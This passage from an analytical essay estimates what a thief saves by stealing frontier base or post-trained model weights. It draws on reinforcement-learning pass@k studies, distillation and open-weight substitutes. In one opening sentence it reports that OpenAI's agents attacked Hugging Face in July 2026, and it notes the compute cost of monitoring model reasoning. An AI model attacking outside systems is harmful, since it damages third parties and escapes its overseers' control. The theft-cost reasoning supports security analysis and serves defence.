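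Lambert gives several reasons why large-scale reinforcement learning costs more than small experiments suggest: long attempts need memory and models to grade them, tasks now last hours or days, and monitoring adds to the expense. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring models' reasoning takes about 20% of the compute used to run those models.

He also shows a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining falls from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. Counting only these two categories, the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 7% to 89%. These are an outside firm's figures, the most recent quarters are projections, and the categories may include experiments,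 so the share for any one model can't be determined from them.

Lambert's argument is mainly about the cost of doing the work oneself. It suggests that post-training is becoming more expensive to repeat, but not necessarily more expensive to copy. Developers rely heavily on distillation in the current recipes he describes, and many now merge their specialist models into one student by on-policy distillation. Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). So distillation can transfer frontier skills when the copier has full access to the teachers. A thief with the post-trained weights has the same full access as the developer, while a customer does not.

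A thief also can't copy a model through a service that doesn't exist yet. If the developer uses the model only internally, or sells it to a few vetted customers, a thief who has only the base model may have no outputs to learn from. The thief would then have to repeat the post-training or copy an older model.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

A stolen base model would be more valuable if it already contained most of what reinforcement learning later brings out. Researchers have argued about whether it does since Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k for a large k shows how many it is capable of solving.

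The models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

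Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in one set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning. They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's answers itself. They concluded that RLVR makes good answers more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at both small and large k, so it had learned something from its teacher that the base could rarely, if ever, produce.

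One reply is that combining old skills can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes long solutions possible by improving simple steps that the model can already do sometimes. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60% of attempts. Even with 128 attempts per problem, the model that gets half its steps right would solve only about 12% of such problems, so improving the steps can make problems practical to solve.

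*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were not measurably active in reasoning early in training but were by the end. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model could do. The evidence from the chess study by Shen and colleagues is mixed, because on hard puzzles reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that had been unlikely but also strengthened some wrong ones.

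Yue and colleagues did not test tasks with many turns, where new skills seem most likely to matter. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three agentic benchmarks of this kind. The base models were given a light harness, meaning a simple prompt and software that tolerates badly formatted tool calls. The post-trained models were much better with one attempt, but many of the base models overtook them when given more attempts.

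The largest Gemma 4 model they tested, with 31 billion parameters, shows the pattern clearly. Both versions made 128 attempts at each task in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44% |

The base model solved more tasks at least once but solved no task every time. It overtook the post-trained version after about three attempts, whereas a smaller Gemma model had not done so after 128. Oh and colleagues turned off the post-trained models' explicit reasoning for the main comparison, which probably removed some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. WebShop tasks are also far shorter than a day of software engineering.

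An even newer study, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), supports the same view with weaker evidence. It followed a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model through 13 checkpoints. On school mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but pass@256 rose during training, whereas Yue and colleagues found that it fell.

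The evidence suggests that RLVR in small and medium-sized models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but it doesn't show that the same is true of the largest runs. Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems in their controlled experiments, and nobody has published a similar comparison for a frontier model that received as much reinforcement learning as pretraining.

### What each answer means for a stolen base

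If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, a thief who can check answers automatically may be able to skip it and rerun the base model until an answer passes. Suppose the base model solves a type of task in 5% of attempts and the post-trained model in 50%. The thief then needs 20 attempts on average instead of 2. At $0.44 an attempt, the average cost of a task in Cursor's benchmark, the extra attempts cost about $8 per task. A thief with fewer than about 1.9 million such tasks would spend less on extra attempts than on a $15 million substitute.

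This works for finding a program that passes its tests or a proof that software can verify, but not when the thief can't recognise a good answer or when a failed attempt does irreversible damage. For those uses, the thief has to make the base model more reliable. That can be expensive even if the model could already produce every successful behaviour, because most of the cost of reinforcement learning comes from searching for those behaviours.

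The Gemma result is also a reason for a thief with a good checker to want the base weights as well as the post-trained ones, because the base model can solve some tasks that the post-trained model never solves.

If reinforcement learning adds abilities, more attempts with the base model won't supply them. The thief has to learn from the finished model, repeat the training or steal the post-trained weights, which makes those weights more valuable. But a strong base still matters, because reinforcement learning can't get started on a task that the base never solves. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and theoretical work described in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) both point to this limit.

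A better base therefore also lowers the cost of post-training, because reinforcement learning takes less compute to produce each success. If a stolen base solves a task in 2% of attempts and a public one in 0.2%, the thief needs on average 50 attempts per success with the stolen base and 500 with the public one.

### Base models have substitutes too

There are cheap alternatives to a stolen base model as well as to the post-training. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia have all published base models that anyone can download, and Cursor built Composer on one of Moonshot's open models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a four-month lead is equivalent to about 2.5 times as much effective compute.

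That lead may be worth a lot to a rival developer, but much less than the cost of training a frontier base model from scratch. It also limits the value of post-trained weights, because many open-weight models come with their post-training already done. A thief who can wait four months, or who is satisfied with slightly older abilities, may save nothing by stealing either the base or the post-trained weights. The delay is probably longer for a model that the developer has not yet released.

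Pretraining could also become much cheaper. Magic, an American company that builds coding models, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for about $0.5 million. It then trained with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports better results than any public base model. It estimates that reaching that level with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

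Magic measured how well the models predicted text they had not seen, in bits per byte, and then calculated how much compute its recipe would need for the same score. Its compute advantage over V4 Pro was 48-fold on private code, 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems and 21-fold on mathematics papers. Magic deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, so the recipe may be less efficient for a general model.

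Magic reported these results itself. The company Fireworks helped verify the open models' scores, but this doesn't verify the score of Magic's own model. Models that predict better are usually more capable, but Magic did not compare the base models on tasks, before or after post-training. The $0.5 million also excludes the research that produced the recipe, and a thief would have to repeat, buy or steal that research. Magic says the newest models from Moonshot and Meta suggest gains of only 2.5 and 3.3 times over Kimi K2, so a 50-fold improvement is not yet normal in the industry.

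### When each kind of weights saves more

A thief who has the post-trained weights rarely needs the base too, so only the share of the saving from each stage varies. The table uses the invented budget and its competent rival, and assumes that a comparable public base is a perfect substitute.

| The thief's alternatives | Saving from the base | Extra saving from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No comparable public base, distillation works | $100 million | $15 million |
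| No comparable public base, distillation fails | $100 million | $80 million |
| 50 times cheaper pretraining compute, distillation fails | $41 million | $80 million |
| Comparable public base, distillation works | $0 | $15 million |
| Comparable public base, distillation fails | $0 | $80 million |

In the third row, the $60 million pretraining run would cost $1.2 million, but the thief would still need $40 million of experiments.

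Stealing the weights mostly saves a thief the cost of the base model when that base is well ahead of any public one and the thief can query the finished model freely. This fits a rival that has its own post-training team and targets a model whose main strengths are in short tasks, such as mathematics. If public bases are nearly as good, most of the saving comes from post-training, especially when the stolen model's advantage lies in long tasks or its developer has not released it.

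Thieves without a training team can't run a large distillation campaign either. Any saving they make comes almost entirely from the post-trained weights, unless they can check a base model's answers.
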